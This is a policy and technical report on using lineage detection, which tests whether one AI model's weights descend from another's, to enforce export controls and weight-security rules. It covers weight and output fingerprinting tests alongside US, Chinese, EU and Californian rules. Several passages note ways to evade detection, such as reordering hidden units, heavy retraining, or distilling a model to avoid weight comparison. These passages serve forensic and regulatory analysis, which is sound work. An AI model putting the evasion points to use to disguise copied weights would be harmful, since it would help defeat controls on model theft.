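# Lineage Detection as an Enforcement Tool for Controls on Frontier Model Weights

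## What is lineage detection, and where would it fit in enforcing controls on model weights?

Lineage detection tests whether one AI model descends from another. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many developers modify an existing one and release the result under a new name. Most respect the original model's licence, but *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that some falsely claim to have trained from scratch. A lineage test looks for traces of the original model in the new one.

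Developers want lineage tests to enforce licences, and security teams want them because a flaw in a parent model tends to pass to models derived from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that knowing which model caused a harm can guide the response. Governments that restrict who may hold a certain model could also use these tests, because officials need some way to recognise the model after someone has altered it. No government has announced that it uses lineage tests for this purpose.

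### Why a copied model is hard to get back

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers over very many examples until the outputs are good, and this is the expensive part. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who gets the finished weights avoids that expense. He still needs computers to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running one at under half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is about three quarters of a word). He also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers connect, but he may be able to infer it from the weights.

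Weights are also a file, so copying them leaves the original in place and working, and the owner may notice nothing. The weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to spot. But a copy that gets out cannot be recalled. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, studied openly available weights under a presidential order and concluded that developers cannot rescind access after release, because anyone who has downloaded the file can pass it on. RAND counted at least one model among the best of its day, and perhaps a second, whose weights had already got out.

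People disagree about how controls should apply to model weights. Weights are in one respect easier to control than know-how, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as scattered across code, documents and people's heads. They form a single digital object that a rule can name and an inspector can compare with another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable goods, but that published weights are more like encryption than centrifuges, so governance should move to the hardware. Lineage detection would restore some of the missing traceability, but only after weights had been copied, since a test cannot prevent copying.

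The simplest way to trace a file is to compute its hash, a short string that is the same for identical files. A hash can identify only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A few minutes of further training are therefore enough to defeat the check. A more useful method has to work even after a model has been modified in the usual ways.

### How one model becomes another

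Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write it as θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where θ is the parent's weights, D the new training data, c the training settings and θ′ the child's weights. The child's weights depend on the parent's, but not the reverse. Fine-tuning also tends to leave much of the parent intact. Wang and colleagues build on earlier work that split each table of weights into strong and weak directions and found that fine-tuning mostly changed the weak ones. The strong ones, which hold most of what the model first learned, barely changed. NTIA notes that customising a model usually takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch.

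Quantization stores the same weights at lower precision, much like rounding, and pruning removes some of them. Neither needs new data. Nor does merging, which combines the weights of several models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, every mainstream method comes close to a weighted average:

W ≈ α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + αₙWₙ, with the shares α adding up to 1.

A merged model has several parents, in proportions that an analyst can sometimes recover. For one merge whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from samples of the weights. A rule about derivatives would have to say how large a share counts, because the mathematics can't settle whether a model with, say, 5% from a controlled parent is a derivative.

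In distillation, a developer instead trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", often by sending the teacher many questions and using its answers as training data. The student ends up behaving somewhat like the teacher but does not inherit its weights. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that American AI companies have warned the authorities about rivals who distill their models.

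### Inheriting weights and imitating outputs

Descent leaves a trace because developers who train models separately start from different random weights. Training changes the weights a lot, but two runs with different starting points end up with different arrangements, even on the same data. A fine-tuned model shares its parent's starting point and most of its training path. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started from independent random values.

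A common way to measure this is to treat part of each model's weights as a long list of numbers, giving vectors u and v, and compute their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|). The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated vectors with many entries.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, used a refined version that first subtracts a component shared by independently trained models of the same design. They trained small language models of about 30 million weights and derived others from them. Quantized copies scored 0.999 on average against their parents, fine-tuned ones 0.980 and pruned ones 0.937. Distilled students scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models (0.003). Distillation did have a small effect, raising the students' agreement with their teachers about the next word by 1.4 points. With three students and so small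 a gain, the experiment is weak evidence about very close imitation. But the low score follows from how distillation works, since even a better student would have its own weights.

This is why Thakur and Khoury class a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if it copies the teacher's outputs perfectly. Cisco, the networking company, has published a definition of model provenance that does count knowledge distillation. It lists nine routes by which one model can derive from another, and classes distillation as indirect descent. It also lists eight cases that look like descent but do not count. OpenLLaMA, for example, shares its architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) with Meta's Llama 2, but its makers trained it from scratch.

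A regulator who adopted Cisco's definition but relied on comparing weights would miss every distilled model, because weight comparison can't detect distillation. This report follows Thakur and Khoury in defining a derivative as a model made by altering another model's weights, which excludes distilled students. Under this definition, comparing outputs can produce false matches, because two models can answer alike for reasons other than shared weights.

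### What a test consists of

A lineage test compares a reference model, which is subject to controls, with a suspect model that may descend from it. The result, called a lineage finding, means little without an error rate and a description of the tester's access. Testers also run control models, which they know are unrelated to the reference, to measure how much similarity arises by chance. The test's false positive rate is the share of unrelated models it wrongly reports as related. Bin Adil and Aamir consider such a false accusation the worst failure a lineage tool can have, worse than missing a copy.

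A tester with white-box access can read the suspect model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send it inputs and read the replies. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) found across more than 600 models that black-box access can be enough to detect descent in many cases. Ogawa and colleagues use what they call gray-box access, in which the tester can't see the weights but can see how probable the model finds each word of a given text. Testers also often have more access to one model than the other. In *Stemma* (2026), the tester has detailed access to the reference model but only a text interface to the suspect, much like an owner who has found a suspicious chatbot online.

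The tester looks for a fingerprint, a feature that identifies a model and its descendants. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides fingerprints into two kinds. An intrinsic fingerprint is a by-product of training, like the pattern in the weights that Thakur and Khoury measured. An injected fingerprint (Xu and colleagues say "invasive") is one the owner plants, for instance by training the model to give a fixed odd reply to a secret phrase. The owner has to plant it before the model gets out. If a model leaks without one, the tester has only the intrinsic kind to work with.

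Researchers also use "lineage" in two senses. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses the word for a directed relation, in which one model is the parent and the other is the child. Thakur and Khoury test only whether two models share an ancestor, and their score is the same whichever model comes first. This difference matters a good deal for enforcement.

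### From leak to penalty

In a hypothetical case, a company named Calder trains a model, Calder-1, and its government forbids it to send the weights abroad. An employee of a business partner copies them anyway. Some months later, a foreign firm launches a chatbot called Harbour, which it describes as its own work but which is Calder-1 after a few weeks of fine-tuning. To enforce the rule, someone must suspect Harbour, someone must test it, an authority must judge the result, and a penalty must follow.

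The start of this story has a real precedent. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to Xu and colleagues, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model, made public by an employee of a business partner. That confirmation was enough to identify the model. Calder might be less willing to confirm a leak, since an admission could expose it to punishment. It may also have kept no copy of Calder-1 from the day of the theft, in which case the tester would have no exact copy to compare against.

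**Suspicion.** Someone has to have a reason to suspect Harbour. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and the field in which uploaders name the parent model is optional and unverified. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that over 60% of models on the site document no parent. Comparing every model with every other is not feasible for now. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, estimate that charting such a site with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Harbour may also never appear on a public site, and outsiders cannot examine a model that runs only inside a company or a ministry.

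**Testing.** If Harbour is available only as a chatbot, the tester can examine only its replies. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that regulators could require temporary white-box access to a suspect service and match it against a registry of fingerprints. A regulator could enforce this on a firm in its jurisdiction, but a foreign firm can refuse. The firm can also try to disguise the model. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test, which is reasonable when auditing ordinary products but not when looking for stolen models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* accepts that people can get around provenance techniques with some effort, but still expects them to be useful, as fingerprints are to the police. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*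 (2026) takes a similar view.

**Judgment.** Even a strongly positive test result needs other evidence. Thakur and Khoury call their score "not a legal determination" and want it read together with release records and human review. One reason is that a test for shared ancestry does not show which model, if either, derived from the other. If Calder and the foreign firm had both started from the same public model, the test could report a relation although nobody had stolen anything. A positive result also does not show who took the weights, when they did so, or whether Harbour's makers bought them in good faith from a middleman. It also matters who ran the test. In 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei's Pangu model derived from one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

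**Penalty.** The body that reaches a verdict needs somebody it can punish, and Harbour's owners may have no staff or money in the country concerned. A fine is useful as a deterrent to others who might copy a model, because even a heavy one does not bring the weights back.

A leak leads to a penalty only if all four steps succeed, so the other three limit how much a better test can help. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of leaks would end in a penalty (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A perfect test would raise that to about 34% (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) if the other steps stayed the same.

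### Three kinds of control

The same positive result would do different work depending on the rule behind it.

Export controls restrict what may leave a country without a licence. NTIA records the argument that limits on open weights could keep "countries of concern" from building on advanced models. The offence would be the transfer, and the accused would be whoever sent or received the weights. A model's descent from controlled weights is only indirect evidence of a transfer. If Calder-1 had lawful users abroad, investigators would still need to find out which copy Harbour came from.

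A weight-security duty obliges the developer to guard its weights, so in the invented case the accused would be Calder itself. If Calder never released the model, finding a descendant in a stranger's hands would show that the weights got out, even if investigators didn't know how. This would not prove that Calder was at fault, because a careful company might still lose its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), drawing on RAND's work, warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. Calder would also have a conflict of interest, because it holds the reference model needed to prove the leak, and that proof would hurt it.

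Agreements between states are the hardest of the three. Two governments might promise not to build derivatives of a certain model, or to keep its weights in a few data centres whose security the other side can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the second arrangement a promising way to monitor how a model is used. A lineage test could then help show whether a copy had escaped. But the reference model and the suspect model may both be state secrets, neither government has much reason to trust a tester chosen by the other, and no court has authority over both unless they agree to create one.

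## Which rules could a lineage finding help enforce?

A lineage finding has legal effect only if a rule depends on whether one model descends from another, and as of December 2026 few rules do. The US rule that dealt with derivatives in most detail has gone unenforced since May 2025. A US order on two named models lasted 18 days, and China's controls are still a draft. Current duties in the European Union and California apply to the developer who guards the weights, not to whoever obtains a copy.

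### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The United States restricts exports of sensitive goods and technology through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. In January 2025, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the regulations, covering the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. The Bureau regarded computing effort as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and officials would normally have refused one outside a list of 18 partners such as Japan and Germany. But companies headquartered in those places could have received weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

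The entry excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one, since people have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download.

Derivatives of a controlled model were also controlled. The count of operations included later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned copy always had at least as many as its parent. For models made abroad with controlled American chips, a note to the rule also covered versions modified by fine-tuning, quantization "or other techniques". In the invented case from the previous section, the firm would not have avoided the control by fine-tuning Calder-1 into Harbour. The Bureau did not set a minimum share of a controlled model that a merged model had to contain to be covered.

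Derivatives of a published model were exempt if the developer added only limited training. The limit on extra operations was

L = max(2.5 × 10²⁵, 0.25 N)

where N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If N is 10²⁶, both terms come to 2.5 × 10²⁵. If N is 4 × 10²⁶, the limit rises to 10²⁶. (The rule's introduction gives the fixed term as 2 × 10²⁵, which conflicts with the entry itself.)

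Under this exemption, a positive lineage test would help the exporter, who would want to show that the model came from a published one. But the test can't show how much training followed. A developer can train for a long time in very small steps, so the distance between two sets of weights is at best a rough guide to how much computing was used to get from one to the other. The exporter would also need training records.

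The Bureau's rule also covered some distilled models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If that other model was itself unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations that trained it. Suppose a student took 10²⁵ operations to train, half of them on answers from an unpublished teacher that took 2 × 10²⁶. The student's total would have been at least 2.1 × 10²⁶, so exporting it would have required a licence, but an inspector who relied on comparing weights would have cleared it.

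No exporter ever had to comply with the rule. Compliance was due on 15 May 2025, and on 12 May the Bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice. In July 2026 the Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still linked it to a planned rulemaking titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

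### Publication and free speech

The Bureau justified the exemption for published weights on the grounds that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks. Opponents of licensing also make a constitutional argument. They say that publishing weights is speech, and that requiring a licence first restrains speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow.

The best precedent for First Amendment objections to controls on weights comes from the fight over encryption exports in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that code is functional as well as expressive, and that the government has more room to regulate its function. The argument is harder to make for weights than for source code, because nobody writes weights by hand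 and hardly anyone can read them. But researchers do publish weights to share findings, and others learn from studying them. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects weights.

The objection has little force against a rule on secret transfers, because someone who sells stolen weights to a foreign ministry isn't publishing them. A thief who posts them online is a harder case. The Bureau's conditions for approved data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), protected "intentional publication" of weights, but the exemption in entry 4E091 relied on a general definition of published material and did not mention intent. A company that later downloaded the stolen file could have argued that its model derived from published weights. A lineage test that traced the model to the leaked file would have supported that defence.

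### The June 2026 directive on Claude

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau uses to tell one company that a particular item now needs a licence. Anthropic then needed a licence for any export of the models, including to its own foreign employees. The Diffusion Rule had exempted foreign employees of American companies.

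Cyber Security News reports that the letter relied on the Bureau's legal powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government did not publish the order, and Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models.

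The directive raised a dispute over whether giving someone access to a hosted model is an export. On a narrow view it is not, because the user only exchanges text with the model and the weights never cross a border. The Bureau had leaned this way for years. Its 2009 guidance treated remote computing as a service outside the regulations, and the Diffusion Rule put no new limits on access through programming interfaces. On a broader view, a foreign intelligence service that can use a model at will has most of what officials wanted to deny it, wherever the weights are stored. Mayer Brown calls the extension to access unprecedented and says it left cloud companies uncertain. In November 2026 Commerce took a different approach to remote computing and required licences for certain chips that serve Chinese customers.

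A lineage test would help enforce a limit on access only if somebody had copied the weights. Someone who only queries a model receives no weights, and a foreign employee may see the weights at work without copying them. In both cases there is no derivative to find, so investigators would look at account records and server logs instead.

Even then, whether a transfer broke the directive can depend on its date. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce first allowed Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners, then dropped the licence requirement altogether in a letter of 30 June. If Anthropic had sent the weights to a foreign partner without a licence on 20 June, it would have broken the directive, but on 10 June or 2 July it would not have. A lineage test on the partner's model would give the same result in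 all three cases.

Unlike a general rule, a letter of this kind names the models, so nobody has to prove how many operations went into training them. The company that receives it can't plead ignorance of the requirement, but a third party who obtains the weights from someone else has received no such letter. It is also unclear whether a modified copy would have counted, since the quoted wording of the withdrawal letter refers to "the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention derivatives.

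### China's draft controls

China's approach to access is the reverse of the June directive's. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A model that meets any one of three thresholds would be controlled. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

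The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Since Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, an accused exporter could often claim to be using a public one, and a lineage test could help check the claim. To prove a violation, officials would also have to show that the model met a threshold and that somebody deployed it abroad without permission. Descent from a restricted model would be good evidence of what the model was, but it would not establish that anyone had exported it, because the same derivative could lawfully run inside China.

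### American measures against distillation

In April 2026 both the White House and Congress acted against foreign companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments. The memorandum claims, as quoted by Asia Times, that foreign entities, mainly in China, use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models. The Next Web reports that it commits the government to sharing intelligence with AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The memorandum instructs officials but does not create an offence.

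The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April, would go further by requiring the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and by authorising sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

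Neither measure is mainly about stolen weights, despite the word "theft" in the bill's title, so a negative result from a weight comparison would not clear a company of distillation. A similar style of answering would not prove distillation either. The most direct evidence is a record of who sent the questions. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026, it cited 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). Investigators would still have to connect those accounts to a company and show that the company trained a model on the answers.

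A weight comparison could still help check the accusation. If a suspect model shared weights with the American one, the government would be dealing with a leak or a break-in, which calls for a different investigation and perhaps a different rule.

### Duties to guard weights

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for them. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its signatories commit to protecting weights against insiders as well as outside attackers, and to reporting a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2026.

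Under separate Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. A few weeks of light fine-tuning would usually use far less.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

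For these rules, a finding that Harbour descends from an unreleased Calder-1 would be evidence of a leak, but not of carelessness. It could also start the five-day reporting period under the European code, because Calder would then know about the leak. To show a breach of duty, a regulator would have to compare Calder's security at the time with what the law or Calder's own framework required, and a lineage test doesn't help with that comparison.

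The European reporting period starts when a developer learns of a breach, so a company that never tests suspicious models may never have anything to report. Legislators who want developers to use lineage tests would have to require testing in some circumstances, or at least not penalise companies for what they find.

### What descent leaves unproved

The Diffusion Rule is the best full example because its text is detailed enough to break into parts. Suppose it were in force, Calder were American, and Harbour's makers were in a country outside the list of partners. With a strong positive result from a lineage test, the US government would still have most of its case to prove.

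| What the government must show | Does the lineage finding show it? | Where the missing evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-1 fell under entry 4E091 | No | Calder's training and release records |
| Harbour derives from Calder-1 | Largely, within the test's error rate; some tests cannot tell parent from child | Dated copies of both models |
| Someone sent the weights abroad, or passed them on there | Only by inference | Network logs, storage devices, witnesses |
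| No licence or exception covered the transfer | No | Licensing records, the recipient's ownership |
| The transfer happened while the rule applied | Only within a range of dates | Logs, messages, payments |
| The accused made or arranged the transfer | No | Access records, contracts |
| The accused knew, if the charge requires it | No | Internal messages, price, warnings received |

Finding out who took the weights is hard because every copy is identical. If Calder, its cloud provider and a licensed partner all held Calder-1, a descendant of one copy looks like a descendant of any other. Calder could reduce the problem by planting a different fingerprint in each copy before handing it over. Even then, the test would show which partner's copy escaped, but not which employee or hacker took it.

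A test can narrow down a little when the copying happened. Developers save versions of a model during training, and a suspect that matches the final version can't come from a theft that happened before that version existed. If Calder finished the model in March and Harbour appeared in November, the copying happened between those dates. That is enough to show that a rule was in force at the time if it applied throughout those months, but not if it applied for only 18 days.

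The route matters because people along it have different legal duties. Calder's partner may have held the weights lawfully in France and sent them on without permission. Harbour's makers may have bought them from a middleman in a third country, or downloaded a derivative that someone else had fine-tuned and renamed. In each case Harbour descends from Calder-1, but the first unlawful act and the person responsible for it differ.

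The knowledge that the US government must prove depends on the charge. It can seek civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if the exporter made an honest mistake, but criminal penalties require a wilful violation. A buyer who had no part in the export can be liable for acquiring or using the weights if he knew of the violation. US export rules define knowledge broadly, to include being aware of a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoiding the facts.

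Here a lineage finding can help indirectly. If Harbour's makers announced that they had trained the model from scratch, a strong finding suggests that the announcement was false and that they may have had something to hide. But the firm's managers may have believed an employee who passed off stolen weights as his own work, or a contractor who sold them a "new" model. Investigators could test this by asking for evidence of training, such as versions of the model saved during training, computing bills and data records. A firm that trained its own model should have at least some of these.

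A government could make enforcement easier by presuming a violation once it has a strong lineage finding and requiring the holder to show a lawful source. This would suit a model that its developer had never released to anyone. For a model with many licensed users, it would put a heavy burden on small companies that bought a derivative in good faith. A false positive could also force an innocent developer to prove where every part of its model came from.

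## What can a test show with the weights, and what with outputs alone?

In published experiments, testers with access to both models' weights distinguished related from unrelated models almost without error. Testers with only outputs did worse, because two models can behave alike without sharing weights. One output test avoids that problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data, but it needs records that usually only the developer has. Disguising a model can weaken the signal that any of these tests relies on.

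### Comparing weights: the independence test

If Calder-1 and Harbour have similar weights, the tester still needs to know how similar two unrelated models would be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes a test that computes a p-value, the probability of at least this much similarity if the models were unrelated. In this test, two models are unrelated if their training started from independently drawn random weights, so a student distilled into fresh random weights counts as unrelated to its teacher.

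The test uses a symmetry of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping any two of them, together with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. The random starting weights don't favour any order, and standard training methods treat all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce any reshuffled version of Calder-1 as the version Calder got. A tester can make many equally likely copies of Calder-1 by shuffling its units, without retraining. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

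The tester measures how similar Calder-1 is to Harbour, then does the same for, say, 99 shuffled copies. If the models are unrelated, Calder-1 is just one of 100 equally likely versions, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest to Harbour. If Harbour started from Calder-1's weights, unit 5 in Harbour still resembles unit 5 in Calder-1, and the shuffled copies match much worse. With T copies, of which k match Harbour at least as well as the original does,

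p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

so 99 copies can't give a p-value below 0.01.

A faster version gets much smaller p-values. The tester pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks how closely the pairing follows the stored order (unit 1 with unit 1, and so on). For unrelated models the pairing is a random order, and statisticians know how often a random order comes that close. This gives one p-value per layer, and Fisher's method combines the p-values from L layers:

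X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

For unrelated models, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2L degrees of freedom, which the tester uses to calculate the combined p-value. Three layers with p-values of 0.1 each would give a combined p-value of about 0.03. Models like those in the experiments have 32 layers, so a modest signal in each would make the combined p-value much smaller.

The researchers tried this on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The test gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs, and values between 0.16 and 0.88 for four unrelated models compared with Llama 2. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as much as Llama 2's original training and far more than Harbour used in its few weeks of fine-tuning.

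In the same experiment, comparing outputs was misleading. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-word probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

The researchers also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, and found that it was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. This complicates any accusation that a developer used the leaked file, because a model built lawfully on Llama 2 would also test as related to Miqu. To separate the two cases, a tester would have to find something that the suspect model shares with Miqu but not with Llama 2.

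The p-value is valid whatever Harbour's makers did to their model, because the calculation relies only on how Calder trained Calder-1. If an authority acted only on p-values below 0.001, it would wrongly flag about one unrelated model in 1,000. That threshold does not limit how often the test misses copies. If Harbour is a copy whose units have been reordered, the test will usually miss it.

### When the training procedure is unknown

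A tester often doesn't know how the suspect's makers produced it, or whether its units are still in order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a variant for this situation. In many current language models, each layer computes two sets of numbers, the gate and the up-projection, and multiplies them unit by unit. Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both sets in the same way, or the products come out wrong. (The researchers believe this holds in general but have not proved it.)

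The tester runs the same text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by gate values and once by up-projection values. The two pairings recover the same order if Harbour descends from Calder-1, and give unrelated random orders if it doesn't.

There is no proof that this variant gives exact p-values, but in practice it came close. Over 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, and all related pairs had p-values near zero. The researchers also trained two models of 7 billion weights on the same data from different random starts. Tests at four points during training gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027, the last of which would count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the four were independent draws, one that low would turn up about one time in ten, so it doesn't show that the test is faulty. But it is a good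 reason not to use 0.05 as the threshold for accusing anyone.

The variant can also compare models of different sizes and find which parts they share. Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers identified the layers that the smaller model had probably kept, and found that the 8,192 units in the first layer they examined were spread across the original 14,336. They also found that StripedHyena, which has a partly different design, shared some components with Mistral 7B. This would help an authority whose rule covers models that contain only part of a controlled one.

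Neither version shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

### Centered residual signatures

In August 2026 Thakur and Khoury published a score that doesn't need to match up hidden units at all. In current language models, each block of layers adds a correction to a running list of d numbers. To compute the correction, the block multiplies the list by a table of weights W_in, which spreads it over the hidden units, and then by W_out, which turns the result back into d numbers. The tester multiplies the two tables:

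M = W_out W_in

Reordering the hidden units changes both tables, but the changes cancel in the product, so M stays the same.

M is not yet a fingerprint, because training gives it a similar pattern in every model. The numbers on its diagonal grow large together, so that M partly resembles a multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Trying to detect relatives from this shared pattern alone did worse than guessing. So Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

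R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal. The remainder R is specific to one training run. The tester compares the two models' remainders block by block, using cosine similarity, and averages the results. Close relatives score near 1 and unrelated models near 0. On small language models, the subtraction cut the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Thakur and Khoury ran two controlled benchmarks. One used 52 pairs of small networks trained on artificial tasks. In 30 pairs, the models were related through fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or small random changes to the weights. The other 22 paired 16 independently trained models and 6 distilled students with models they didn't descend from. The other benchmark used small GPT-2-style language models, with 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs, including three distilled students among the unrelated pairs.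 In both benchmarks, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Among the language models, the lowest related score was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights removed, and the highest unrelated score was 0.004.

Ordinary cosine similarity between the raw weights also separated every pair on both benchmarks. The new score does better only when the units are out of order. When the researchers shuffled the units of fine-tuned models from four public families, ordinary similarity lost more than 93% of its signal and the new score didn't change.

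They then compared Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with ten public models of the same design. Of the three documented descendants, two scored above 0.99 and CodeLlama scored 0.336. The seven independently trained models all scored 0.0004 or less. CodeLlama scored lower because its developers trained it much further. The score falls as training continues, so a very heavily retrained derivative might eventually look unrelated.

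Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score exceeds the highest score among known unrelated models. This threshold is the test's weak point. With n unrelated models, it can support a p-value of only 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 8 for seven models. CodeLlama's score was more than 800 times the highest unrelated score, which is much stronger evidence than 1 in 8 suggests. But to justify a smaller p-value, the tester would need more unrelated models or assumptions about how their scores vary.

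That would be a problem for a model like Calder-1. Five other developers had trained seven models with LLaMA-2's dimensions, but perhaps nobody outside Calder has trained one with Calder-1's. A threshold from a different design may not carry over, because unrelated models scored as high as 0.20 in a further set of small networks. The independence test avoids the problem because the tester makes the comparison copies by shuffling Calder-1 itself.

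### Comparing outputs with control models

If Harbour is available only as a chatbot, the tester has to compare what the two models write. Nikolić and colleagues ask each model to continue the same short random prompts and record only the next token. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", since almost any model would continue those the same way. They measure similarity by the share of prompts on which two models give the same token.

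Nobody knows in advance what rate of agreement would be suspicious, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models. The tester reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the reference significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the tester sends 1,000 prompts to Harbour, Calder-1 and ten control models. Harbour gives the same token as Calder-1 on 620 prompts. The closest control agrees with Harbour on 500. To test whether the gap could be chance, the tester first pools the two shares:

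p̄ = (620 + 500) / 2,000 = 0.56

The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0222

and the z-score is the gap divided by the standard error:

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.0222 ≈ 5.4

A z-score of 5.4 or more arises by chance about 3 times in 100 million.

Because the tester compares against ten controls, one comparison could look significant by luck. Nikolić and colleagues therefore use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter thresholds for smaller p-values. At an overall significance level of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Here the largest p-value, from the closest control, is far below 0.005, so all ten comparisons pass and the tester concludes that Harbour derives from Calder-1.

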